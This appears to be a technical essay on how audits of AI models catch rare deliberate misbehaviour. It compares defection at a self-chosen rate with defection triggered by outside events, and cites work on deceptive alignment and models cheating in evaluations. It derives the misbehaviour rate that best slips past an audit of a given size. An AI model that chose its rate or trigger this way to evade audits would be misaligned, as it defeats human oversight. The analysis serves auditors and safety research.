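# Rare misbehaviour by AI models and audit budgets when outside events set the timing

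## Audits, triggers and two ways misbehaviour can be rare

In an audit of an AI model, an auditor inspects some of the model's uses and draws a conclusion about the rest. Developers audit a model before release to decide whether to release it, and again afterwards to decide whether to leave it running. Audits work well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If a model does something harmful once in a million uses, an auditor who reads ten thousand uses has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

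A model misbehaves, or defects, when it deliberately breaks the rules people gave it. Designers of safety tests for rare misbehaviour usually assume that the model chooses to misbehave rarely enough that a limited audit will probably miss it. But a model might instead misbehave whenever some outside event or situation occurs, in which case it doesn't control how often the occasion arises.

Models already break rules in ways that are easy to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a cheating model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has really exploited the task or its environment. Misbehaviour that appears in almost no evaluations is harder for auditors to detect.

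### Why auditors sample

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At half a minute per message, a person working an eight-hour day could read 960 of them, so reading them all would take about 2.6 million people. Other AI models can do much of the reading, but they cost money to run and make errors. Every auditor therefore has an audit budget, the number of uses the auditor can afford to inspect.

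Accountants faced this problem long before anyone audited software, and their terms carry over well. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to "less than 100 percent of the items" in an account. Auditors justify this by weighing the cost and time of examining every item against the harm a wrong conclusion would do. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than a full check would, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A larger sample does not reduce nonsampling risk, which covers all other sources of error, including an auditor's failure to recognise an error in an item they examined.

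The PCAOB also requires that every item have a chance of being selected. If a company has left some bills out of its books, an auditor who samples the recorded bills will never find the missing ones, however large the sample. Similarly, an audit of an AI model will miss misbehaviour that depends on a situation the audit does not include.

### Before release and after it

In an upfront audit, an auditor inspects *m* uses of a model before release, and one observed misbehaviour stops the release. If the auditor sees none, the model is released and used *n* more times. A missed failure occurs when the auditor sees no misbehaviour but the model misbehaves at least once in those *n* uses.

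The nearest thing to this in current practice is probably OpenAI's deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the old reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and searches the new replies for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5 Thinking through GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour in advance. Across all the deployments, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the extreme errors could be roughly ten times larger. OpenAI uses these replays to estimate rates. The stop-at-one rule is an idealisation, and it suits a severe deliberate act better than, say, misreported tool use.

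Outsiders can run a version of the same audit by replaying public chat datasets. Williams and colleagues (2026) showed in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that these replays still help estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. The estimates are less accurate, however. OpenAI reports that they are off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on public conversations, compared with 1.75 when based on its own recent ones.

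Neither version reliably detects very rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and at ChatGPT's volume in 2025, behaviour at exactly that rate would have occurred 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a little under a 10 per cent chance of appearing at all in a run of a million. Research on rare events in language models begins with the difference in scale between testing and public use. Events that are almost impossible to observe during testing will still occur with some regularity in public use because the public uses the models so much, according to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026).

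A running audit inspects a fraction *a* of uses after release. OpenAI can repeat its measurements on real traffic once a model is out. The technology news site SecurityBrief reports that less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents escapes its monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups. With *a* so close to 1, there is almost no sampling risk. The remaining risk is mostly nonsampling risk, here the chance that the monitor fails to recognise misbehaviour even when it has the evidence.

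Running audits exist because upfront audits miss things. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI observed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. The later inspection found the problems only after the failures had happened, and staff went without the model during the pause.

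An assessment of audits should also count the work lost when a developer holds back a sound model. Usefulness is the share of a model's possible work that people still get after audits, delays, refusals and withdrawals. A model that could do 100 tasks a week but does 80 has a usefulness of 0.8. Accountants distinguish incorrect acceptance, where a sample supports books that are materially wrong, from incorrect rejection, where it suggests that sound books are materially wrong. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection mostly as inefficiency, since further checks would ordinarily correct it. A developer that has held back a sound model may find further checks harder to get, and it loses the model's work until they are done.

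### What a safety estimate measures

A safety estimate is a probability, and it always refers to some particular mix of inputs. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, gives the definition in Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ an input, $M(x)$ the action the model suggests, $D$ the distribution from which inputs come, and $C$ a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. The quantity to estimate is

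$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\right]$$

or in words, the chance that an input drawn from $D$ leads the model to a catastrophic action. Replace "catastrophic" with "rule-breaking" and the same expression covers misbehaviour in general.

The mix of inputs, $D$, is easy to forget, but changing it can change the measured rate of misbehaviour even when the model and detector stay the same. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this matters. It estimated the chance of severe resource consumption in ten open-weight models and two frontier models, and the estimates varied substantially across both models and prompt distributions. A claim that a model misbehaves once in a million uses is therefore incomplete without a description of those uses.

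Sampling from $D$ fails when the probability of misbehaviour is small. The Alignment Research Center points out that even billions of samples might contain no bad case. Its researchers hope to estimate the probability from the model's internal structure without having to find a bad input, but in their experiments they had not beaten baselines that use importance sampling, which draws rare inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for it. They also argue that a rough estimate would be enough to expose a deceptive model, because a model that causes harm on purpose will do so far more often than a benign model does by accident. This seems right as long as $D$ gives some weight to the circumstances in which the deceptive model would act. Otherwise, the two models can look the same.

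Underestimating how often a model misbehaves can hide a real failure, while overestimating it can raise false alarms or send auditing effort to the wrong place. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes these two harms as the starting point for scoring such estimates. Underestimates reduce safety, and overestimates can too, because an auditor with a fixed budget has less left for the real problem. Overestimates also reduce usefulness directly by keeping models from being deployed.

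### By chance or on cue

Control evaluations, as in UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, test safety measures against a model that the testers assume to be hostile. They usually let the hostile side choose how often it misbehaves. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes this practice. The self-set rate, *p*, is the chance of misbehaviour per use when the model sets that chance itself.

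The alternative has been in the literature since at least 2019, when *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) described a model that has picked up a goal different from the one its developers were training it for. If this goal extends beyond the current round of training, and the model understands what its training rewards and expects training to end some day, then it has a reason to perform well for now, because poor performance would lead the training process to alter it. This condition is called deceptive alignment. Defection, in its original sense, is the moment when the model stops serving the training goal and starts serving its own.

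Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the harm becomes visible only when the model defects, "either randomly or after undergoing a distributional shift", which is a change from training in the kind of inputs the model receives. They doubted that developers could prevent all such shifts. A system that never encounters anything new is not much use for solving new problems, and some differences are hard to remove anyway. A model in the real world may run for longer than it did in training, or may encounter the answer to a calculation that was infeasible during training, such as the factors of the number RSA-2048. Hubinger and colleagues added that a deceptive model might look for opportunities so rare that they would be unlikely to come up in training.

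The paper reports no experiment in which a model behaved this way, and its authors called their work speculative. But the distinction between random and input-driven defection does not depend on the rest of the account. In the 2019 paper, a shift in inputs matters mostly because the model can take it as a sign that training is over. An auditor does not have to assume a particular motive. A trigger is any event or situation outside the model's control after which it misbehaves, whatever the reason.

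The trigger rate, *r*, is the chance that the trigger is present in any given use, which outside events determine. Coverage, *c*, is the trigger's frequency in the audit divided by its frequency in real use. If it appears in 1 of every 10,000 real uses but only 1 of every 40,000 audited ones, coverage is 0.25. Coverage is 1 if the trigger is equally common in both, and 0 if the audit never contains it. When OpenAI replays last month's conversations, situations that occurred that month should appear at roughly their natural frequency. A situation that first arises next month will not appear at all, and OpenAI lists a "world event" among the things that can make past traffic a poor guide.

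"Rare" can thus mean quite different things, which a shop till can illustrate. Suppose a cashier pockets the money on a whim, with the same one in a thousand chance at every sale. An inspector would learn as much from watching a thousand sales on Monday as on Saturday, and the findings would apply equally to next year as long as the cashier's habits stayed the same. This is the random defection of the 2019 paper, in which misbehaviour has a low chance of occurring on every use, and *p* is that chance.

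Now suppose the cashier always pockets the money when the receipt printer is out of paper, which happens at one sale in a thousand, and is honest at every other sale. The owner loses about as much over a year as before, but the cashier's behaviour is no longer random. Theft is rare only because the printer rarely runs out. An inspector will see a theft only if the printer is out of paper during a sale they watch, so one who always begins by loading a fresh roll might watch for weeks and see none.

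Or suppose the cashier will empty the till on the day the owner announces that the shop is closing. That day will come at most once, and the earlier sales records contain no frequency from which to estimate its probability. AI models add a complication because one public event can be a common trigger, affecting every copy of a model at once.

The cashier who is waiting for the announcement has a perfect record until it comes. The cashier with the printer may have one too, if the inspections happened to miss the thefts, and with luck so may the cashier who steals on a whim. The usual calculation turns a clean record into a safety estimate by assuming a small and equal chance of misbehaviour at every use. Does the estimate still hold when misbehaviour is certain to follow a rare situation, or a single event that has not yet happened?

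## What an upfront audit can promise when the model sets its own rate

Suppose a model misbehaves with the same probability *p* at every use. Each use is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so if the uses are independent, the chance that all *m* audited uses are clean is

$$(1-p)^m$$

A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 uses will get through an audit of 1,000 uses about 37 per cent of the time.

The same reasoning covers the *n* uses after release. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one misbehaviour is $1-(1-p)^n$. A missed failure requires a clean audit and a later misbehaviour, so its probability is the product:

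$$\Pr(\text{missed failure}) = (1-p)^m\,\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

This assumes that uses are independent, that *p* is the same before and after release, and that the auditor recognises any misbehaviour they inspect.

Lowering the misbehaviour rate *p* makes a clean audit more likely but later misbehaviour less likely. A model that misbehaves once in ten uses will almost certainly fail the audit, and one that misbehaves once in a trillion uses will probably never do any harm. The auditor's problem is the rates in between, where a model may pass the audit and still misbehave later.

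### The worst rate for the auditor

An auditor who knew *p* could put it into the formula. When the model sets its own rate, the auditor doesn't know *p* and can't assume it has a convenient value, because the model may have chosen it with the audit in mind, whereas nobody chooses a rate fixed by outside events that way. A guarantee that covers every such model has to hold at the value of *p* that is worst for the audit.

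To find it, write *q* for 1 − *p*. The chance of a missed failure is then $q^m - q^{m+n}$. Its derivative is $m q^{m-1} - (m+n)q^{m+n-1}$, which is zero when

$$(1-p)^n = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

Raising both sides to the power *m*/*n* gives the chance of a clean audit, and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the chance of a later misbehaviour, *n*/(*m* + *n*). The largest possible chance of a missed failure is therefore

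$$\left(\frac{m}{m+n}\right)^{m/n}\cdot\frac{n}{m+n}$$

A model that sets its own rate of misbehaviour can pass the audit and then misbehave at least once after release with a probability of up to 0.25 when there are as many uses after release as in the audit, 0.72 when there are ten times as many, and 0.945 when there are a hundred times as many.

Take an audit of 1,000 uses followed by 100,000 uses after release. The worst rate is about 1 in 21,700. At that rate, the auditor should expect 0.046 misbehaviours in the audit, and the public should expect 4.6 afterwards. The auditor catches the model 4.5 per cent of the time. There is a 94.5 per cent chance of a missed failure, and a 1 per cent chance that the model never misbehaves at all. The same audit does much better or worse at other rates:

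| Rate of misbehaviour | Caught in the audit | Missed failure | No misbehaviour at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 21,700 | 4.5% | 94.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 62.6% | 36.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.4% |

The 94.5 per cent is a limit on what the audit can guarantee if the auditor knows nothing about the model's rate. It is not the chance that a typical released model will misbehave. A model that never breaks its rules has no chance of causing a missed failure, and most models might be like that.

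Models may well be able to keep to such a low rate, since those tested in *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) could take a specified action at low rates when asked to.

### Why the ratio matters more than the size of the audit

If *R* is the number of uses after release for each audited use, *n*/*m*, the worst case becomes

$$(1+R)^{-1/R}\cdot\frac{R}{1+R}$$

The worst case depends on the ratio of real uses to audited uses, not on the audit's size alone. It is 94.5 per cent both for an audit of 1,000 uses before 100,000 real ones and for an audit of 10,000 before a million. The misbehaviour rate that produces this worst case falls from about 1 in 21,700 with the smaller audit to about 1 in 217,000 with the larger.

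The dangerous rates lie between 1/*n* and 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of audited uses and *n* is the number of uses after release. A model will probably pass the audit if its rate is well below 1/*m*, and will probably misbehave after release if its rate is well above 1/*n*. With 1,000 audited uses and 100,000 real ones, the two limits differ by a factor of 100. Multiplying both numbers of uses by ten lowers both limits but leaves that factor unchanged.

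A developer can narrow the gap by auditing more or by releasing the model for fewer uses, but neither is easy. To keep the worst case below 5 per cent, an auditor has to inspect about seven uses for every one the public will make, or almost 700,000 uses in the example. Even OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations is small beside ChatGPT's traffic. If we loosely count each conversation and each message as one use, in a single day in mid-2025 the public would have made about 1,900 uses for every one replayed, and the worst case would have been over 99 per cent.

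In these figures, one misbehaviour after release counts the same as fifty. That is reasonable if a single act could be catastrophic. If the harm adds up act by act, the auditor should care more about the expected number of misbehaviours that follow a clean audit, which is $(1-p)^m\,np$. This peaks at about 0.37 times *n*/*m*, when *p* is 1/(*m* + 1). In the example, the peak is about 37 misbehaviours on average, at a rate of 1 in 1,001. So an audit of 1,000 uses limits the expected total harm, even though it gives very little assurance that there will be none.

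### When the assumptions fail

Independence is probably the assumption that real audits come least close to meeting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that test writers produce many of their prompts from a modest number of templates, so a model tends to respond similarly to prompts from the same family. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, $1+(k-1)\rho$, where *k* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but clustering does make a clean result more likely at any given rate of harm, so the simple formula overstates the strength of the audit's evidence.

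It also matters what the auditor counts as a use. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. A developer deciding on release needs that rate because users receive individual responses.

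Assuming a constant rate is less of a problem within the audit. If the rate varies from one audited use to the next, $(1-p)^m$, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour, becomes a product with one term for each use. For a given average rate, that product is largest when all the terms are equal, so variation makes the audit more likely to catch misbehaviour. A rate that is lower in the audit than after release is much more harmful, because the audit then measures the wrong rate.

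Failing to recognise some misbehaviour has much the same effect as auditing fewer uses. If the auditor recognises only half of the misbehaviours they inspect, auditing 1,000 uses is roughly equivalent to auditing 500 with perfect recognition. In the example, the ratio then doubles to 200, and the worst case rises from 94.5 to 97 per cent.

### The rule of three

A clean audit still puts an upper bound on the model's rate. To find the 95 per cent bound, look for the value of *p* at which a clean audit would have only a 5 per cent chance:

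$$(1-p)^m = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $m\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*m*, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean uses, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model misbehaves less often than about once in 333 uses.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths has shown only that the risk is probably below 3 per cent. Regulatory guidance on drug safety now also recommends the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can assign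 an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. This happens when people treat an upper bound as an estimate. A clean audit of 1,000 uses could not rule out rates of misbehaviour below one in 333, but it does not suggest that the model misbehaves that often.

In the example, a model that misbehaved at the bound of once in 333 uses would do so about 300 times in 100,000. The worst rate for the auditor, 1 in 21,700, is 65 times lower than the bound. An auditor can therefore be right to claim 95 per cent confidence in the bound and still have almost no protection against a missed failure.

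Kaur calculates how quickly a clean result becomes less informative as harm becomes rarer. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is a good test for a model that responds harmfully 1 per cent of the time, because such a model would get a clean result only 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance of a clean result rises to 59 per cent at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95 per cent at 1 in 10,000. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks are informative about common harms and that critics who call them worthless go too far. After a clean run of AdvBench, the developer should report the upper bound on the harm rate, about 1 in 174, as well as the absence of harmful outputs.

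In the worked example, too, a clean audit changes the auditor's beliefs only slightly. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds between a model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves once in 21,700 uses. The second model passes an audit of 1,000 uses 95.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result lowers its probability only from 50 to 49 per cent.

By the rule of three, certifying that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion clean runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). The paper proposes proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and sampling only the rest. If the unproved part covers a thousandth of the input distribution, the sample can be a thousand times smaller. The nearest equivalent for a neural network may be the Alignment Research Center's attempt to estimate risk from a model's internal structure.

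### How much evidence a stronger promise takes

An auditor may want to promise something about the whole period after release, not just about the rate per use. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out the cost of such a promise for tests of dangerous capabilities. They asked how many failed attempts an evaluator has to observe before certifying that an AI agent has at most a small chance, *ε*, of completing a dangerous task in *B* attempts. If the task has a single step and the evaluator accepts a probability *α* of wrongly certifying an unsafe agent, the answer is roughly

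$$\ln(1/\alpha)\cdot\frac{B}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of clean results required grows in proportion to *B*, so the guarantee again depends on the ratio of later uses to audited ones. With 100,000 uses after release and both *α* and *ε* at 5 per cent, the auditor needs nearly 6 million clean results.

That is far more than the 700,000 or so needed to keep the chance of a missed failure below 5 per cent. The difference comes from models that probably won't misbehave. A model with a 6 per cent chance of misbehaving after release has at most a 6 per cent chance of causing a missed failure, even without an audit, but the stricter certificate still requires the audit to catch it 95 per cent of the time.

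Tasks with several steps can need much less testing to certify. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues considered a task with four steps and a million attempts, where the evaluator wants to limit the chance of completion to 1 in 10,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, about 1,200 clean results are enough, because the agent has to succeed four times in a row and the small probabilities multiply. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the evaluator needs about 16 million. The reduction also requires that the agent's chance of success at each step never exceed the chance measured in the audit, whatever has happened before. This condition fails if success at every step depends on one shared cause. There is no reduction for misbehaviour that takes only one act.

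### Audits for rare errors in 2026

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) includes a table of the number of audits needed to find at least one failure. In those audits, an auditor questions an AI company's staff to see whether they understand research that AI helped to produce. The same arithmetic applies to audits of AI models, provided that auditors select the work at random and failures are independent. The first three rows below come from the paper. The last two extend the calculation to lower rates, and the figures in the final row are rounded.

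| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance of detection | 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 1 in 21,700 | 15,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget that would reliably expose a widespread loss of understanding. That seems fair, since staff whose understanding is slipping do not adjust their failure rate to the auditor's budget. The table is less reassuring for a model that sets its own rate, because the auditor has to assume a failure rate from the table before choosing a budget, and the model's actual rate may be different.

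*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) audited AI research agents using 96 trials, slightly more than the 90 needed to rule out a rate above 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. But if the true rate were 1 per cent, there would be a 38 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 96 trials.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It proves that no analysis can detect miscalibration about as large as the model's error rate when the sample is expected to contain less than about one error. Measuring calibration error that precisely takes even more data. The number of labelled examples needed grows with the square of 1 over the error rate, so it quadruples when the error rate halves. The number needed to catch a deliberate misbehaviour only doubles when the rate of misbehaviour halves, and one clear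 case is enough. There is also no sharp threshold, since an audit expected to contain one misbehaviour has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the audit in the worked example is expected to contain only 0.046 misbehaviours, so it would very probably find none.

Wang also proved that a judge without access to correct answers can't reliably measure calibration, however many outputs it reads. The proof does not cover deliberate rule-breaking, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI reviewer's errors will disappear in a larger sample.

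Auditors can sometimes do better than plain random sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to identify partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare failure, and periodically shift the sampling budget towards them. In their experiments on safety-related tasks, this estimated rare probabilities more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling. The method needs some internal sign of the failure before it happens, which may be absent in a model that misbehaves on purpose.

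In another approach, the auditor decides during the audit what to inspect next and when to stop. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when used this way, because an auditor who keeps checking the results will eventually find a pattern by chance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system will do badly on some group of inputs. If the system has no bad group, the auditor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. An auditor who reaches 20 units can therefore stop at once and report a failure.

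Zhou and colleagues found that this sometimes took as few as 20 observations, but they were looking for groups that made up at least 5 per cent of inputs, which is far more common than one use in 21,700. They also proved that until the auditor has used up the budget set for finding a failure, a valid test's power to certify that the search will fail cannot exceed the test's error rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* found that allowing the auditor to stop at any time changes the constants in the required sample size but not how it grows as failures become rarer.

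The adaptive auditor works faster by learning where the system does badly. In a test on software that extracts social information from clinical notes, accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones. A model that misbehaves at the same rate on every use has no weak category, so choosing inputs carefully will work no better than picking them at random.

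## The same audit when outside events set the rate

Suppose a trigger appears in one use in 1,000, and a model misbehaves whenever it appears and never otherwise. The model has the same 37 per cent chance of passing an audit of 1,000 uses as one that misbehaves at random in one use in 1,000.

Misbehaviour that always follows its trigger can still be given a probability, because the trigger itself turns up by chance. Software engineers have argued over the same point in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard classes all software failures as systematic, not random, because a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. Some people conclude that statistics has no place in studying these failures. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects that conclusion, because the process that presents inputs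 to the program may well be random, in which case the failures are random too.

### The argument in four premises

A rate fixed by outside events is never worse for the auditor than the worst rate a model could set for itself. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The trigger is as common in the audit as in real use, so coverage is 1.
2. Its occurrences are independent, so its presence in one use does not change its chance of appearing in another.
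3. The trigger rate, *r*, is constant.
4. The auditor recognises any misbehaviour in the uses they inspect.

Given the premises about coverage, independence and constancy, every use contains the trigger with the same probability *r*, before release and after it. The model misbehaves whenever the trigger is present and the auditor always recognises it, so the audit is clean exactly when it contains no trigger. The chance of a missed failure therefore follows the formula for a self-set rate, with *r* in place of *p*:

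$$(1-r)^m\,\left[1-(1-r)^n\right]$$

When a model sets its own rate, the worst case is the highest value this formula takes at any rate. The formula's value at *r*, the rate set by outside events, can't exceed that maximum. With 1,000 audited uses and 100,000 later ones, the maximum is 94.5 per cent, and the formula reaches it only if the outside trigger happens to occur about once in 21,700 uses.

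The argument compares a fixed rate only with the worst self-set rate. A model that chose to misbehave once in a million uses would be a much smaller problem for this audit than a trigger that appears once in 10,000. At some self-set rates, misbehaviour would be very easy to catch. In a toy example by Hubinger and colleagues, a model that cannot tell which episode it is in does best by defecting with a probability of about 0.61. At that rate, it would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing an audit of ten uses.

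The argument also doesn't help an auditor who knows nothing about *r* and still wants a guarantee. That auditor has to allow for every possible rate, including 1 in 21,700, and so gets 94.5 per cent again. To do better, the auditor needs some information about the trigger or a good reason to average over the possible rates.

Coverage is the most fragile premise. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test results for ordinary programs predict performance in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in service. They noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. If the audit never contains the trigger, the chance of a clean audit is 1 at any budget, and the ceiling no longer holds.

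The assumptions that incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate can also easily fail, because outside events tend to cluster and can affect many copies of a model at once. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within a deployment than between deployments. Changes to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, may account for some of that variation.

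The comparison depends less on the auditor recognising every case of misbehaviour. Overlooking some cases has the same effect as shrinking the audit, whether the misbehaviour is random or triggered, so the worst self-set rate is still the ceiling. The comparison fails only if triggered misbehaviour is harder to recognise than random misbehaviour. Overlooking cases does limit how rare a misbehaviour the audit can detect, especially if the auditor needs several sightings to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their procedure would find any new kind of misalignment that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 items, so they could expect to detect new kinds that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 items. If a single sighting had been enough, the same calculation would have given about 1 in 132,000.

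### Common triggers, rare triggers and the ones in between

The table gives the chance of a missed failure for five trigger rates, with 100,000 uses after release. The last column shows the effect of doubling the audit.

| Trigger rate | Triggers expected in 1,000 audited uses | Triggers expected after release | Missed failure, 1,000 audited | Missed failure, 2,000 audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
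| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.00004 | under 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| *Worst self-set rate* | | | 0.945 | 0.906 |

As with self-set rates, the dangerous range lies between 1/*n* and 1/*m*. The audit will probably contain a trigger much more common than this range, and the public will probably never encounter one much rarer.

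How rare a trigger must be to keep the risk low depends on how much people use the model. If people went on to use the same model 10 million times, the chance of a missed failure for a one-in-a-million trigger would rise from 0.095 to 0.999.

Real inputs can easily produce rates in the dangerous range. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 produced nine kinds of disallowed content in deployment. The rates ran from 3.7 per 100,000 replies for self-harm to 110 per 100,000 for sexual content, and eight of the nine were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Averaged over the nine rates, the missed-failure chance would be 0.77 for an audit of 1,000 uses before 100,000 real ones. OpenAI's samples were far larger than 1,000, and most of these failures were probably not deliberate. But their rates depend partly on how often users raise a subject, which the model doesn't control.

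### What a larger audit buys

Doubling the audit from 1,000 to 2,000 uses is well worth it for a trigger that appears once in 1,000 uses. The second thousand uses also have a 63 per cent chance of containing the trigger, so the chance of a missed failure falls from 0.37 to 0.14. For a trigger that appears once in 100,000 uses, the second thousand have only a 1 per cent chance of containing it, so doubling the audit lowers the chance of a missed failure only from 0.63 to 0.62.

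When the model sets its own rate, doubling the audit lowers the worst case from 0.945 to 0.906. The worst rate also changes with the budget, from about 1 in 21,700 to about 1 in 25,400, whereas a fixed rate would not. For a single doubling, this change in the rate makes almost no difference. If the rate had stayed at 1 in 21,700, the figure would have been 0.903.

With much larger audits, the difference is substantial. If the auditor inspects 10,000 uses, a trigger fixed at 1 in 21,700 has a missed-failure chance of 0.62, against 0.72 for the worst self-set rate. At 100,000 audited uses, as many as the public will make, the fixed trigger's chance falls to 0.01. The worst self-set rate is then about 1 in 144,000, and its missed-failure chance is still 0.25. An auditor therefore needs to inspect far more uses to reach near-certainty against a self-set rate than against a fixed trigger.

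One objection to calling an outside rate fixed is that developers seldom audit once and stop. They find a fault, correct it and audit again, which removes the common triggers first. Littlewood and Strigini described the same process in debugging. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold, from 6,380 units to 74,364. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

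A developer who keeps correcting a model until it passes should therefore expect any remaining triggers to be mostly rarer than 1 in *m*, where *m* is the size of the audit. Nobody chose these rates, but they depend on the audit budget because the audit filters out the more common triggers. The auditor is still better off than if the model had set the rate based on the audit, because nothing steers the remaining triggers towards the worst rate, and many will be too rare to matter.

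### When the auditor does not know the trigger rate

An auditor will rarely know *r*. Suppose they think it lies somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100, and consider each power of ten in that range equally likely. This is a belief spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and it gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/*r*. The average chance of a missed failure is then

$$\frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}\int_a^b (1-r)^m\left[1-(1-r)^n\right]\frac{dr}{r}$$

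where *a* is 1 in 10 million and *b* is 1 in 100, so $\ln(b/a)$ is about 11.5. Very little of the integral lies outside these limits, so it is safe to extend them to 0 and 1. The part of the expression that contains *n* is the sum of a geometric series:

$$\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r} = 1+(1-r)+(1-r)^2+\dots+(1-r)^{n-1}$$

Multiplying each term by $(1-r)^m$ and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\frac{1}{m+1}+\frac{1}{m+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{m+n}\approx\ln\frac{m+n}{m}$$

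With 1,000 audited uses and 100,000 later ones, this is ln 101, or about 4.6. Dividing by 11.5 gives an average of about 0.40.

The average is 0.40 in this example because the dangerous range spans two of the five powers of ten covered by the auditor's belief. Doubling the audit lowers the average to 0.34, and each further doubling lowers it by roughly another 0.06, as long as the audit remains small compared with later use.

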